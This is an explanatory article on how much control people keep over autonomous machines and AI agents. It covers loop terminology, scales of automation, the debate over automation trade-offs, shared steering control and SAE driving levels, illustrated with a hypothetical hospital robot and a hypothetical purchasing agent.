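# Determining and communicating how much control humans retain over AI and robotic systems

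## What does it mean for a human to keep control of an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or software that carries out some part of a task without a person directing each step. Aircraft autopilots, delivery robots and AI programs that write and run code are all autonomous to some extent. Human control over such a system is the power of identified people to determine what it does. They can set limits beforehand, intervene while the system runs, or review and reverse what it did. Nearly every autonomous system leaves people some control, so the useful questions are how much control there is and who has it.

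How much control a person keeps matters for safety, because a person can prevent an accident only with the means and the time to step in. It also matters for responsibility. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, considered holding the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself responsible when such a weapon kills unlawfully, and found every option unsatisfactory. Users also need to know which duties are still theirs. *History and future of human-automation interaction* (Janssen, Donker and colleagues, 2019) reviewed five decades of articles in one journal and found a growing body of work on automation for people who have no training in it. Such users may expect too much of a system and stop monitoring it when that is still their job.

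### Control, autonomy and capability

Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human involvement, and capability is how well it performs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, though the two are easy to confuse because people tend to give better systems more freedom. (An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools to reach a goal set by a user.) A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper describes a highly autonomous agent with very limited capability, whose only tool is a calculator and which works through large volumes of sums in the background of an application without supervision.

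Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, make the same distinction from the perspective of a company that uses agents, ExxonMobil. They grade what an agent can do separately from what the company allows it to do, and the first grade sets only an upper limit on the second. They compare the agent to an employee who could do a job unaided but still needs approval first. They applied the scheme to a data engineering agent already in use at the company, and deliberately gave it a lower level of permission than its capability would have supported.

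How much control people have over a system depends on more than its autonomy. Suppose a hospital lets a robot run unattended all night, on one corridor, at walking pace. The robot's autonomy is high because nobody is involved until morning, yet the hospital has already settled most of what the robot can do. A clerk who must approve several hundred AI recommendations a day, with no time to read them, has little control even though the system has little autonomy on paper. Control also depends on what a system can reach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for an agent's tools, its permissions and the other systems it can communicate with. Narrowing the action space gives people more control without requiring anyone to watch the agent.

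The word "autonomy" is also ambiguous between managing without help and choosing one's own aims. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) calls the first self-sufficiency and the second self-directedness. A robot that crosses a building unaided is self-sufficient, but it is hardly self-directed if someone else always decides what it carries and where.

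### Who has control, over what, and when

How much control people keep is too broad a question to answer at once, but it can be split into three: who has control, what they control, and when they can use that control.

Several people usually share control. The user asks the system to do something. A remote operator drives, guides or advises a machine from elsewhere through a communications link. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses two terms from the European Union's AI Act for the organisations involved. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, while the deployer uses it under its own authority. At home, the user and the deployer may be the same person. In a hospital, a nurse who sends for a robot is a user and her employer is the deployer, and the nurse and her employer have very different powers over it.

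People can control a system's goals, its plans for reaching them, its individual actions, or only whether it keeps running. A person can have one of these powers without the others. Someone with a stop button can end a bad action but may be unable to choose a better one, and the person who set the goal may not be able to reach the button.

A person can act before, during or after an autonomous system's action, but clock time is a poor guide to which of these applies. Baum and Laux ask whether the person can step in before a decision takes effect. If a batch of decisions waits overnight for a reviewer, the reviewer can still change every one of them. If the decisions took effect yesterday, reading the log today can only improve later ones, unless somebody can undo what happened. Review afterwards therefore gives control over an action only if the action is reversible. In Zheng and colleagues'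 examples, developers can roll back an AI agent's changes to stored code, but nobody can call back commands that an agent has already sent to an industrial chemical process.

Often one person has control during an action and another has control afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report before it does harm. The developers have the slower job of redesigning or retraining the system so that it stops making the error.

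### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for human control is the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person is in the loop if they must approve each action, on the loop if they watch and can intervene, and out of the loop if they do neither. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues against this whole vocabulary in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase "in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA. That review divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without, and the "on the loop" category came later.

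Baum and Laux offer a good test of whether a person is in the loop or on the loop, which is what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop, acting as a gate, if the process halts, and on the loop, acting as a switch, if it continues. Someone whose signature is required is a gate even when signing has become routine. Someone who only has a few seconds to object is a switch, even if the screen looks much the same in both cases.

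People applying the test must still choose which decision to apply it to, and they may choose different ones. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process in question is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, because the driver steers and chooses when to switch the system on. If the process is only maintaining speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop. Baum and Laux describe a vehicle that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks routes that a person can override, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The same person is in the loop for the lane change, on the loop for the route, and unable to intervene in the braking. The label therefore describes a person's relation to one kind of decision and is close to meaningless when applied to a whole vehicle.

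DiNapoli also objects that the vocabulary sets no standard for how good the human's involvement must be, and that it ignores people who shaped the system's behaviour earlier. Human Rights Watch had already addressed the first problem by treating a weapon as effectively out of the loop when its human supervision is very limited. Baum and Laux address the second by counting advance limits as a way of being on the loop, so long as someone can inspect the results and revise the limits. In their vehicle example, a person who adjusts the sensitivity of the emergency brake would qualify. That stretches the phrase a long way, so it is clearer to call such bounds operating limits (on where, when, on what and for how long a system may act) and to keep "on the loop" for a person who is watching. For military targeting, DiNapoli would drop the loop terms and ask for "meaningful human control", which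 is roughly control that makes a system respond to human reasons and leaves an identifiable person answerable.

### Supervisory control

Supervisory control is an older engineering idea that describes the human's work rather than the human's position. A person sets goals and monitors while a machine executes. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, explains the name by comparison with an office supervisor, who gives general directions to staff. The staff turn these into detailed actions and send back summaries of the results. In supervisory control, a computer plays much the same role as the staff. The report's simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing.

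Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. Small adjustments happen almost continuously during monitoring, an intervention leads to new instructions somewhat later, and lessons reach the next plan only after a long interval. They also point out that the supervisor cannot follow everything in a complex system and sees it only through the computer, a weakness that any account of human control must address. If the computer's summary leaves something out, the supervisor has no reason to intervene.

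*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the cycle to AI agents and concludes that oversight can no longer rely mainly on monitoring. An agent may take many small steps, each harmless, that add up to serious harm. There is little point in delegating the work if a person must check every step, but a person who checks only the overall pattern may not see it until the harm is done. The paper proposes that people put more of their effort into planning and instructing, by writing rules and specifying when the agent must hand a matter back, and then into learning, by inspecting logs and revising the rules.

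The office comparison is also weaker for AI agents, as Baum and colleagues point out. A manager can ask an assistant whether she sees why something matters, and both can draw on habits they picked up in the same workplace. An AI agent has no such background, and a conversation with it may not change its later behaviour, so someone has to spell out what human staff would take for granted. The argument against relying on monitoring is strong, but the alternative depends heavily on people anticipating which rules will be needed.

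### A hospital robot and a purchasing agent

Our example is a hypothetical robot that carries supplies around a hospital. It combines features of two real machines, Moxi and TUG. Moxi has worked in more than 25 US hospitals, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). TUG tows carts of linen and waste.

Either people or software can set a hospital robot's goal. In a 2020 interview with IEEE Spectrum, Andrea Thomaz, who runs Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics, described nurses calling the robot over for a job. She also described connecting it to the electronic health record so that software can infer what is needed without anyone asking. At Froedtert Hospital in Milwaukee, supervisors queue jobs for the TUG robots and a member of staff watches for problems on a workstation or tablet, Health Facilities Management reports. Passers-by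 can also stop Stanford Hospital's TUGs immediately by touching them, and the robots pull over when a fire alarm sounds, according to Health Facilities Management's *Robots assist Stanford Hospital's environmental services team*.

Providers can continue to monitor and change their robots after selling them. TUG's maker has a team in Pittsburgh that monitors all its robots around the clock and responds to alerts, according to the company's account in Yardi's *Medical Robots*. Diligent uses data from working hospitals to update Moxi's software, which changes how the robots behave long after a hospital has accepted them. Moxi's safety and navigation functions run on board, so it can finish a delivery without Wi-Fi. However, a robot that does not need the network can also keep moving when a remote operator has lost contact with it.

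The purchasing agent is hypothetical, modeled on the email-handling "Secretary Agent" that is the running example in a paper by Baum and colleagues. An office manager at a clinic tells it to keep gloves, paper and cleaning products in stock. The clinic gives it a list of approved suppliers and a monthly budget, and requires the manager's approval for any order above $200. For smaller orders, the agent compares prices and buys on its own. A bookkeeper reviews the orders every Friday.

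| System | Who | Over what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital robot | Nurse (user) | The goal of one trip | Before |
| | Hospital (deployer) | The job queue, and operating limits such as staying out of patients' rooms | Before |
| | Staff member or remote operator | Single actions, when something goes wrong | During |
| | Passer-by | Stopping, by touch | During |
| | Provider | How the robot navigates and reacts | Before, and afterwards through updates |
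| Purchasing agent | Office manager (user) | The goal | Before |
| | Office manager (user) | Single orders above $200 | During, as a gate |
| | Clinic (deployer) | Suppliers, budget and the $200 threshold | Before |
| | Bookkeeper | Returns, and changes to the rules | After |
| | Provider | The underlying model and the tools on offer | Before, and afterwards through updates |

"A human is in control" is true of both systems, but it would mislead almost anyone who relied on it. The nurse decides what the robot fetches, but the robot picks its own way around a trolley in the corridor. The visitor can stop the robot but cannot send it anywhere. At the clinic, the manager must approve a $250 order but not a $150 one. Eight orders of $150 in an afternoon would come to $1,200 without anyone's approval, and only the monthly budget could prevent them, if the clinic set it low enough. On Friday the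 bookkeeper can return unopened gloves, but not a non-refundable purchase. If the clinic lowers the approval threshold to $20, the manager must approve nearly every order, even though the software is the same.

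## How do scales of automation state the human's share of the work?

A lower approval threshold gives the clinic's office manager more control and also more work. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to put a number on how tasks are divided between people and machines, so that a designer and an operator can mean the same thing by "semi-automatic". Before then, they tended to assign each function entirely to a person or a machine. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) traces that habit to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what people do better and what machines do better. The list had no category for tasks that a person and a machine do together.

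### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and arms that a person controls from a distance. At the time, divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, and computers had become small and cheap enough to take over part of the work. In the same years, engineers at MIT built an arm that an operator could teach to unscrew a nut. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and tugged, then started again if the tug met resistance. It ran this routine alone, but the operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick.

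An operator who supervises such a routine falls between steering the arm and being absent, and the ten levels describe the positions in that range. The table paraphrases the 2000 version, which most people now cite, and applies it to the choice of a new route when the hospital robot finds its usual corridor blocked.

| Level | What the computer does | The robot at the blocked corridor |
|---|---|---|
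| 1 | Offers no help | A supervisor finds a way round and drives the robot along it |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The robot lists every open route |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The robot lists the three quickest |
| 4 | Suggests one | The robot recommends the lobby, and the supervisor enters that route or another |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the human approves | The robot waits for a yes, then goes |
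| 6 | Gives the human limited time to veto, then acts | The robot leaves in 30 seconds unless the supervisor objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The robot goes and sends a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | The robot goes, and the supervisor can look up the detour in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it decides to | The robot sends a message only if its software rates the delay as serious |
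| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The robot goes, and nothing the supervisor does affects the route |

Up to level 4, the computer finds and sorts options, but the human still makes every choice. From level 7 upwards, the human has no say before the computer acts, and the levels differ mainly in what the human is told. Most of the human's control is therefore lost between levels 5 and 7. At level 5 the computer needs the human's approval to act, at level 6 the human can only veto the action, and at level 7 the human is only notified of it.

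Baum and Laux's test separates approval from veto by what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose the robots meet 50 blocked corridors in a night and the supervisor misses one message in five. The same ten missed messages leave ten robots waiting at level 5, but at level 6 those robots take detours that nobody has checked.

Which result is worse depends on the expected loss from each. Let D be the loss from leaving a robot waiting, W the loss from a wrong detour, and q the chance that the robot's choice is wrong. A missed message leads to a loss of D under approval and an average loss of q × W under veto, so approval is better when D is less than q × W. If waiting takes up 5 minutes of staff time, a wrong detour takes up 60 and the robot is wrong 2% of the time, q × W is only 1.2 minutes, so veto is better. If a wrong detour could take the robot through an isolation ward and require 1,000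 minutes of cleaning, q × W rises to 20 minutes and approval is better. At level 7, the robot sets off whether or not the supervisor is paying attention. She can only call it back or change the rules for the next night.

Level 6 covers the widest range of real situations. In the 1978 wording, the computer informs the human in plenty of time to stop the action. By 2000 the wording had changed to a restricted time for veto, and Sheridan's nine-level version of 2014 keeps the restriction. A system is at level 6 whether the person has three seconds or three hours to veto the action, although three seconds may be too short to read the message.

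One system can also be at several levels. The clinic's purchasing agent is at level 5 for orders above $200. For smaller orders, it is at level 7 if it reports every order to someone and at level 8 if the bookkeeper has to open a log to see them. The scale leaves out some other forms of control, such as a visitor stopping the hospital robot by touching it or a rule confining the robot to one corridor.

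The scale also omits who can change the level of automation while the system is running. Sheridan distinguishes adaptable automation, in which the human changes the settings, from adaptive automation, which changes its own settings in response to something it measures, such as traffic or altitude. In 2014 he found almost no adaptive control in aviation. Adaptive automation is attractive when an operator is overloaded, but designers would need a quick, reliable measure of workload and would have to decide how long the machine should wait before taking control.

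### A separate level for each stage

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system has a profile of four levels rather than a single number. In a hospital, a monitor can draw attention to abnormal symptoms, software can combine them into a diagnosis and recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump can deliver the drug. The hospital may automate the diagnosis completely and leave the treatment to a physician, or do the reverse.

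What counts as a high level of automation depends on the stage. Approval and veto make sense for decisions, but not for information. At a low level of information automation, a screen might highlight late deliveries and still show the others. At a higher level, the screen would hide the punctual deliveries, so the user could not check whether the software had sorted them correctly.

Here is a possible profile for the hospital robot, for two of the things it does.

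| Stage | Choosing the next delivery | Getting there |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: software reads stock levels and health records | High: sensors scan the corridor |
| Analysing | High: software predicts which ward will run short | High: software recognises a trolley and estimates the delay |
| Deciding | Middle: software proposes a job and a supervisor approves it | High: the robot picks a detour and logs it |
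| Acting | Low: a nurse loads the drawers by hand | High: the robot drives itself |

On the ten-level scale, the choice of deliveries would be at level 5, because a supervisor approves each one. The profile also shows that software has done all the reading and predicting. The supervisor has full authority over the decision but almost no independent knowledge of the facts behind it, so if the stock record is wrong, she will probably approve the wrong delivery.

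Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers choose what to automate. Designers first consider how a profile would affect people's workload, awareness of the situation, skills and tendency to rely on the machine too much. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

A drawback of profiles is that designers cannot always rank them. Suppose one robot analyses the situation and lets a nurse choose the route, while another shows her only raw camera pictures but chooses the route itself, subject to her veto. The first robot is more automated at the earlier analysis stage, and the second at the later decision stage. Nobody has found a common unit for comparing the two stages, so designers cannot say which robot is more automated overall.

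### Levels for robots and for surgery

Robotics already divided tasks into sensing, planning and acting. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) uses this division to define ten levels of robot autonomy, based on whether the human, the robot or both do each part. In batch processing, the person makes the plan and the robot carries it out. In decision support, both develop plans and the person chooses one. In executive control, the person gives only an abstract goal, such as a place for the robot to go. The nurse's request for supplies is close to executive control.

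Two of their levels differ only in whether a person or the robot notices trouble. In one, a person watches the robot and steps in when it is struggling. In the other, the robot asks for help. A hospital where one member of staff looks after twenty robots will want the second kind, because she cannot watch them all. But a robot can only ask for help with difficulties it recognises, so it will not call anyone if it has gone to the wrong ward and not detected the mistake.

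In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use large language models and found that the robots' degree of autonomy varied widely.

In *Medical robotics*, Yang and colleagues (2017) proposed a shorter scale for surgery, with levels from 0 to 5. A robot that only follows the surgeon's commands is at level 0, even if it scales a large hand movement down to a tiny one. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a similar scale that starts at level 1. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared between 2015 and 2023.

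| Level | The surgeon's part | Share of the 49 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Controls the robot continuously, with some help or guidance from it | 86% |
| 2. Task autonomy | Chooses and starts a task, such as a row of stitches, and watches | 8% |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Selects or approves a plan that the robot has produced | 6% |
| 4. High autonomy | Supervises while the robot makes medical decisions | None |
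| 5. Full autonomy | None | None |

These are shares of cleared devices, not of operations, so a robot used in thousands of hospitals counts the same as one that hardly anybody bought. Because 42 of the 49 robots are at level 1, a hospital can learn very little from the scale about how the available products differ. The scale is more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether robots have begun to plan operations. By 2023, three robots had begun to do so, with a surgeon's approval.

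### When human and machine steer at the same time

Most of these levels assign each part of a task to one party, but two parties can act on a steering wheel at once. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, draw on Sheridan and Verplank's distinction between sharing control, when human and computer work on the same task at the same time, and trading control, when they take turns. A driver who uses adaptive cruise control and a system that nudges the wheel shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed.

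De Winter and colleagues want to reserve the term "shared control" for tasks that either the human or the machine could do alone in the right conditions. A collision warning does not qualify, because it only advises. The computers that stabilise some military aircraft do not qualify either, because no pilot could do that job by hand.

Shared control comes in two main forms. In haptic shared control the machine applies a force to the steering wheel, which the driver can feel and resist, and the position of the steering wheel still sets the angle of the road wheels. The other form has no physical link of that kind. Software takes a command from each party and blends them, in the simplest case with the formula

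u = (1 − a) · u_human + a · u_machine

where u is the command that reaches the vehicle and a, a number from 0 to 1, is the machine's weight. Suppose a is 0.7, the human steers 10° left and the machine steers 4° right. Counting left as positive,

u = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−4) = 3 − 2.8 = 0.2

and the vehicle steers 0.2° left. The human supplied 30% of the input and got one fiftieth of the turn. Had the machine steered 5° right, the vehicle would have turned half a degree right, against the human's command. Had both steered 10° left, the human would have got the whole turn. A 30% share of the input is therefore not a 30% share of control, because the result depends on how far the machine disagrees.

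The weight does correctly show how much extra steering by the human changes the turn, with each extra degree adding 0.3°. To turn 10° left against the same machine input, the human would have to steer almost 43° left. If the controls stop at 30°, the human can get a left turn of at most 6.2°.

Even that assumes the machine's command stays the same. A machine designed to follow its own path will steer harder as the vehicle departs from it. Once it commands about 4.3° right, it cancels the human's 10° completely. The vehicle may end up shifted slightly sideways, with no lasting turn. In some designs, the software also raises or lowers the weight according to its confidence, so the person may not know their share at a given moment. A specification of blended control should therefore include the largest turn a person can make while the machine opposes it, and whether a can be set to zero.

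The driving paper presents a disagreement among its three authors about whether shared or traded control is better. One argues that haptic shared control keeps drivers engaged, so that they catch the automation's errors. Another argues that traded control is the more promising way to make roads safer. An earlier review by de Winter and a colleague found that shared control improved only slightly on manual driving, but defenders of shared control reply that its purpose is to keep the driver involved. All three agree that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones, such as, presumably, a quiet motorway.

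Designers can also define a level of automation by listing the actions the machine may take, without using a percentage. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, do this for systems in which people and machines act together. They simulate a driver, reduce the simulation to a simple model with a limited number of states, and treat driving as a game between the automation and that model. Software then searches for a strategy that avoids every unsafe state whatever the modelled driver does. If there is none, designers can give the automation more actions, such as braking as well as warning, or refine the driver model. This method gives a definite answer about whether a level is safe, but only for drivers who behave like the model, and it has so far been demonstrated only in a simplified driving scenario.

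### Do the levels predict how people perform?

A level of automation is more useful if it predicts how well people work with a system, particularly when the system fails. More automation is expected to improve routine work but leave people less able to cope when the automation stops. Christopher Wickens, a co-author of the four-stage model, called this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

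In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested this in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The original reports seldom gave the size of an effect, so the team worked with ranks. Within each experiment they ordered the conditions from least to most automated, ordered them again by result, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two orders agreed. Tau is +1 if the orders match, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. They then averaged the taus across experiments.

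| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system and its surroundings are doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the lumberjack pattern, with a clear gain in routine work and a weaker loss in recovery. The workload average is the least reliable, because workload fell in six experiments, did not change in four and rose sharply in two. Rank correlations show only how consistently an outcome changes, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34% worse.

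The meta-analysis also linked the four stages to the size of the trade-off. Six of the experiments compared systems that only gather and analyse information with systems that also choose actions. The average across these was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The team concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions, because making the choices keeps them familiar with the situation. This explanation is plausible, but the recovery figure appears to rest on only two of the six experiments. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), one of the 18, found instead that people had a lower workload and better awareness when the machine made the selection.

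The meta-analysis found no best level between full human control and full automation, since each step up in automation seemed to bring some benefit and some extra risk. Designers often hope for a safe middle level, and Sheridan took much of the research to imply that an intermediate level is best.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that any of this applies to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments tested people other than students, and one of those four tested military staff working outside their expertise. The pattern disappeared when Jamieson and Skraaning looked at these four alone. More automation helped airline pilots in routine work, made no difference to air traffic controllers and hurt the military staff's performance. Only the experiment with controllers measured recovery after a failure, and it found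 no effect.

In a study of licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full-scale simulator, more automation changed neither routine performance nor workload, and it improved situation awareness, which had been predicted to decline. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports the same researchers' full test of the lumberjack effect, again with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator.

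Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment could not settle the matter. They objected to the kind of automation it used, its lack of a measure of routine performance and the way it assessed situation awareness. It may also have had too little statistical power to detect an effect. They argued that the operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their conclusion.

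An experiment that finds no significant effect has not shown that there is none, especially with the small groups that are usual when the participants are scarce experts. But people who want to apply a laboratory result to power stations should show that it carries over, and there is little evidence that it does. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, studied a complex control task and found that perceived workload fell with more automation, during disruptions as well as in normal running. Performance also varied least between people at the highest level of automation. The level of automation is a fair guide to what will happen when students learn a simple task in a few hours, but nobody can yet use it to predict the outcome of a failure for a trained crew in a control room.

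Better displays might reduce the trade-off. NASA presentation slides recommend transparency, where the system shows its operators what it is doing, to reduce the problems that follow a failure. The 2014 meta-analysis looked for a benefit from clearer displays and found none, but says it had too few experiments to rule one out.

Some practitioners have given up on levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had trained pilots on a fixed sequence of levels and then dropped it. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations that do not form a single order. At a petroleum engineers' workshop in 2014, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found the levels useful for automating drilling, and nobody said yes. Sheridan himself has come to doubt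 that dividing work between people and machines can be made a science. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as expecting large systems to remain a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

### Two dimensions instead of one

A single scale of automation implies that more automation means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) rejects that assumption and the scales based on it, including the car industry's six levels. He treats human control and computer automation as separate dimensions, each running from low to high.

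An airbag has high automation and low human control, because nobody could react in time. Playing the piano has low automation and high human control, which is what the player wants. A mousetrap is low on both. Shneiderman is most interested in systems that are high on both, such as a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make finer incisions than an unaided hand could. He thinks most tasks that are complex and poorly understood belong in this category.

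He also warns of dangers at both extremes. He counts MCAS, an automatic system in Boeing's 737 MAX, as excessive automation. It relied on a single sensor, the manual did not mention it, and pilots were not trained to override it. Human control can be excessive too, and designers limit it with interlocks. For example, a pilot can engage reverse thrust only when a landing-gear sensor shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

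Shneiderman is right that the trade-off between human control and automation is not a general law, and the hospital robot that runs unattended on one corridor is an exception. But the trade-off still applies to any single decision. At a blocked corridor, the robot either may set off without a person's approval or may not, and adding a second dimension does not change that. High control and high automation can coexist when people control the goals, the limits or the result and the machine handles the steps in between. Shneiderman's diagram also has no units, so two designers could place the same robot in different corners and have no way to settle who was right.

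In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues analyze interdependence, the ways in which each party needs or could use the other's help, instead of measuring amounts. Designers break a task into steps and record whether the party doing each step can do it alone, can do it but not reliably, needs help or cannot do it. They then record whether another party could make the step quicker or more reliable, or whether the step is impossible without that party. The answers determine what each party must be able to observe and predict about the other, and how it must be able to direct the other.

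For the hospital robot's trip to another floor, part of such an analysis might look like this.

| Step | The robot alone | How a person can help | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the lift | Can do it, but sometimes misses the button | A passer-by presses it | A sign that the robot is waiting for the lift |
| Judge whether there is room | Unreliable in a crowd | A passenger waves it in or turns it away | A signal before the robot moves, and a response to "no" |
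| Get out at the right floor | Reliable | No help needed | A display of the destination |
| Hand over medicine | Cannot confirm who is taking it | A nurse must identify herself | A lock that opens only for authorised staff |

Assigning the robot a level of automation would not have produced the second row of the table. A robot that enters the lift unaided might be at level 7 or higher, but the passengers still need to know that it is about to move and how to refuse it. The analysis identifies that requirement for the designer and, in effect, defines the passengers' role. It also includes people whom the scale leaves out, because the table covers anyone who could help.

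Johnson's team used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster-response contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and came first. The win is encouraging, but one skilled team's result does not show how much the method contributed. Shneiderman objects to the method's underlying idea, that computers can be partners or teammates, because he thinks it obscures human responsibility. However, a designer who regards the robot as a tool could fill in the table the same way. The table's length is the greater obstacle. A buyer can compare level 2 with level 3 at a glance, but two robots analysed step by step might come with forty rows each, and many entries would be the designers' own judgements.

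## How do driving levels and vehicle rules divide duties between people and machines?

The car industry settled on a scale short enough for a buyer to compare two products at a glance. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued the scale in 2014 as standard J3016. SAE largely adopted the levels that Germany's highway research institute had published and added one for full automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* is the April 2021 edition. A newer one may exist, because *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary, cites J3016 for an "ADS assistant" role that does not appear in the 2021 text.

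The driving levels describe the roles that a feature's design gives to the person and the machine, but they don't impose duties. Those come from United Nations regulations, which set what a vehicle must be able to do before it goes on sale, and from national laws, which determine who is responsible for an offence or a crash.

### Four tests for a level

J3016 starts from the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, braking, spotting a cyclist, planning a lane change and sounding the horn. It does not include deciding where and when to travel, so the scale does not measure who sets the goal. A passenger who types in a destination at Level 5 has as much control over that choice as a driver at Level 0.

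A driving feature's level depends on who steers and brakes, who watches the road and responds to it, who takes over when the system fails or reaches its operating limits, and whether the system has such limits.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
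| 1. Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2. Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3. Conditional automation | System | System | A person who must be ready | Yes |
| 4. High automation | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5. Full automation | System | System | System | None |

Only sustained automation raises a car's driving level. Automatic emergency braking leaves a car at Level 0 because it acts for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role. Old-fashioned cruise control also leaves a car at Level 0 because it holds a speed without responding to other traffic.

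Driving levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars. SAE International describes a single vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The owner of a "Level 3 car" may therefore do most of their driving at Level 0.

A higher level does not mean more advanced technology. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on enclosed tracks where almost nothing can get in their way. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. SAE International therefore says that accurately describing a feature at Levels 1 to 4 requires both its level and its operating limits, which its standard calls the "operational design domain".

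### One motorway feature at two levels

Suppose a carmaker sells a feature that keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the traffic ahead, but only on motorways in fair weather. The first version is at Level 2 because the system steers and brakes within those limits, while the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when needed.

In the second version, the driver may read a book but must respond when the car alerts them. The system now also watches the road, but a person still takes over when needed and the operating limits are the same, so the feature is at Level 3. The two versions could drive the same way in the same traffic for months, but the person has different duties when something happens.

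| Event | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A lorry has shed its load ahead | The driver must see it, and brake or steer if the car does not | The person does nothing unless the car asks |
| Heavy rain sets in, beyond the operating limits | The driver must judge that the feature is no longer suitable and switch it off | The car must recognise the limit and ask in time |
| A tyre bursts | The driver takes over | The person takes over, with or without a request |

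A Level 3 feature has to prevent itself from operating outside its limits (second row). At Level 2, that job can fall to the driver, who may never have read the limits in the manual.

The third row shows that a Level 3 user still has duties. SAE International calls this person "fallback-ready" and expects them to be receptive, which it distinguishes from monitoring by pointing out that people can notice a fire alarm without watching it. Similarly, the person reading the book should feel a burst tyre pull the car to one side and act on it, but isn't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror.

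After asking the person to take over, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds. If the person still does not respond, the car may stop in its lane with its hazard lights on, but J3016 does not require this at Level 3. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a safe stop by itself, so the person in the driver's seat can sleep. A feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel is still Level 2 if they have to keep watching the road.

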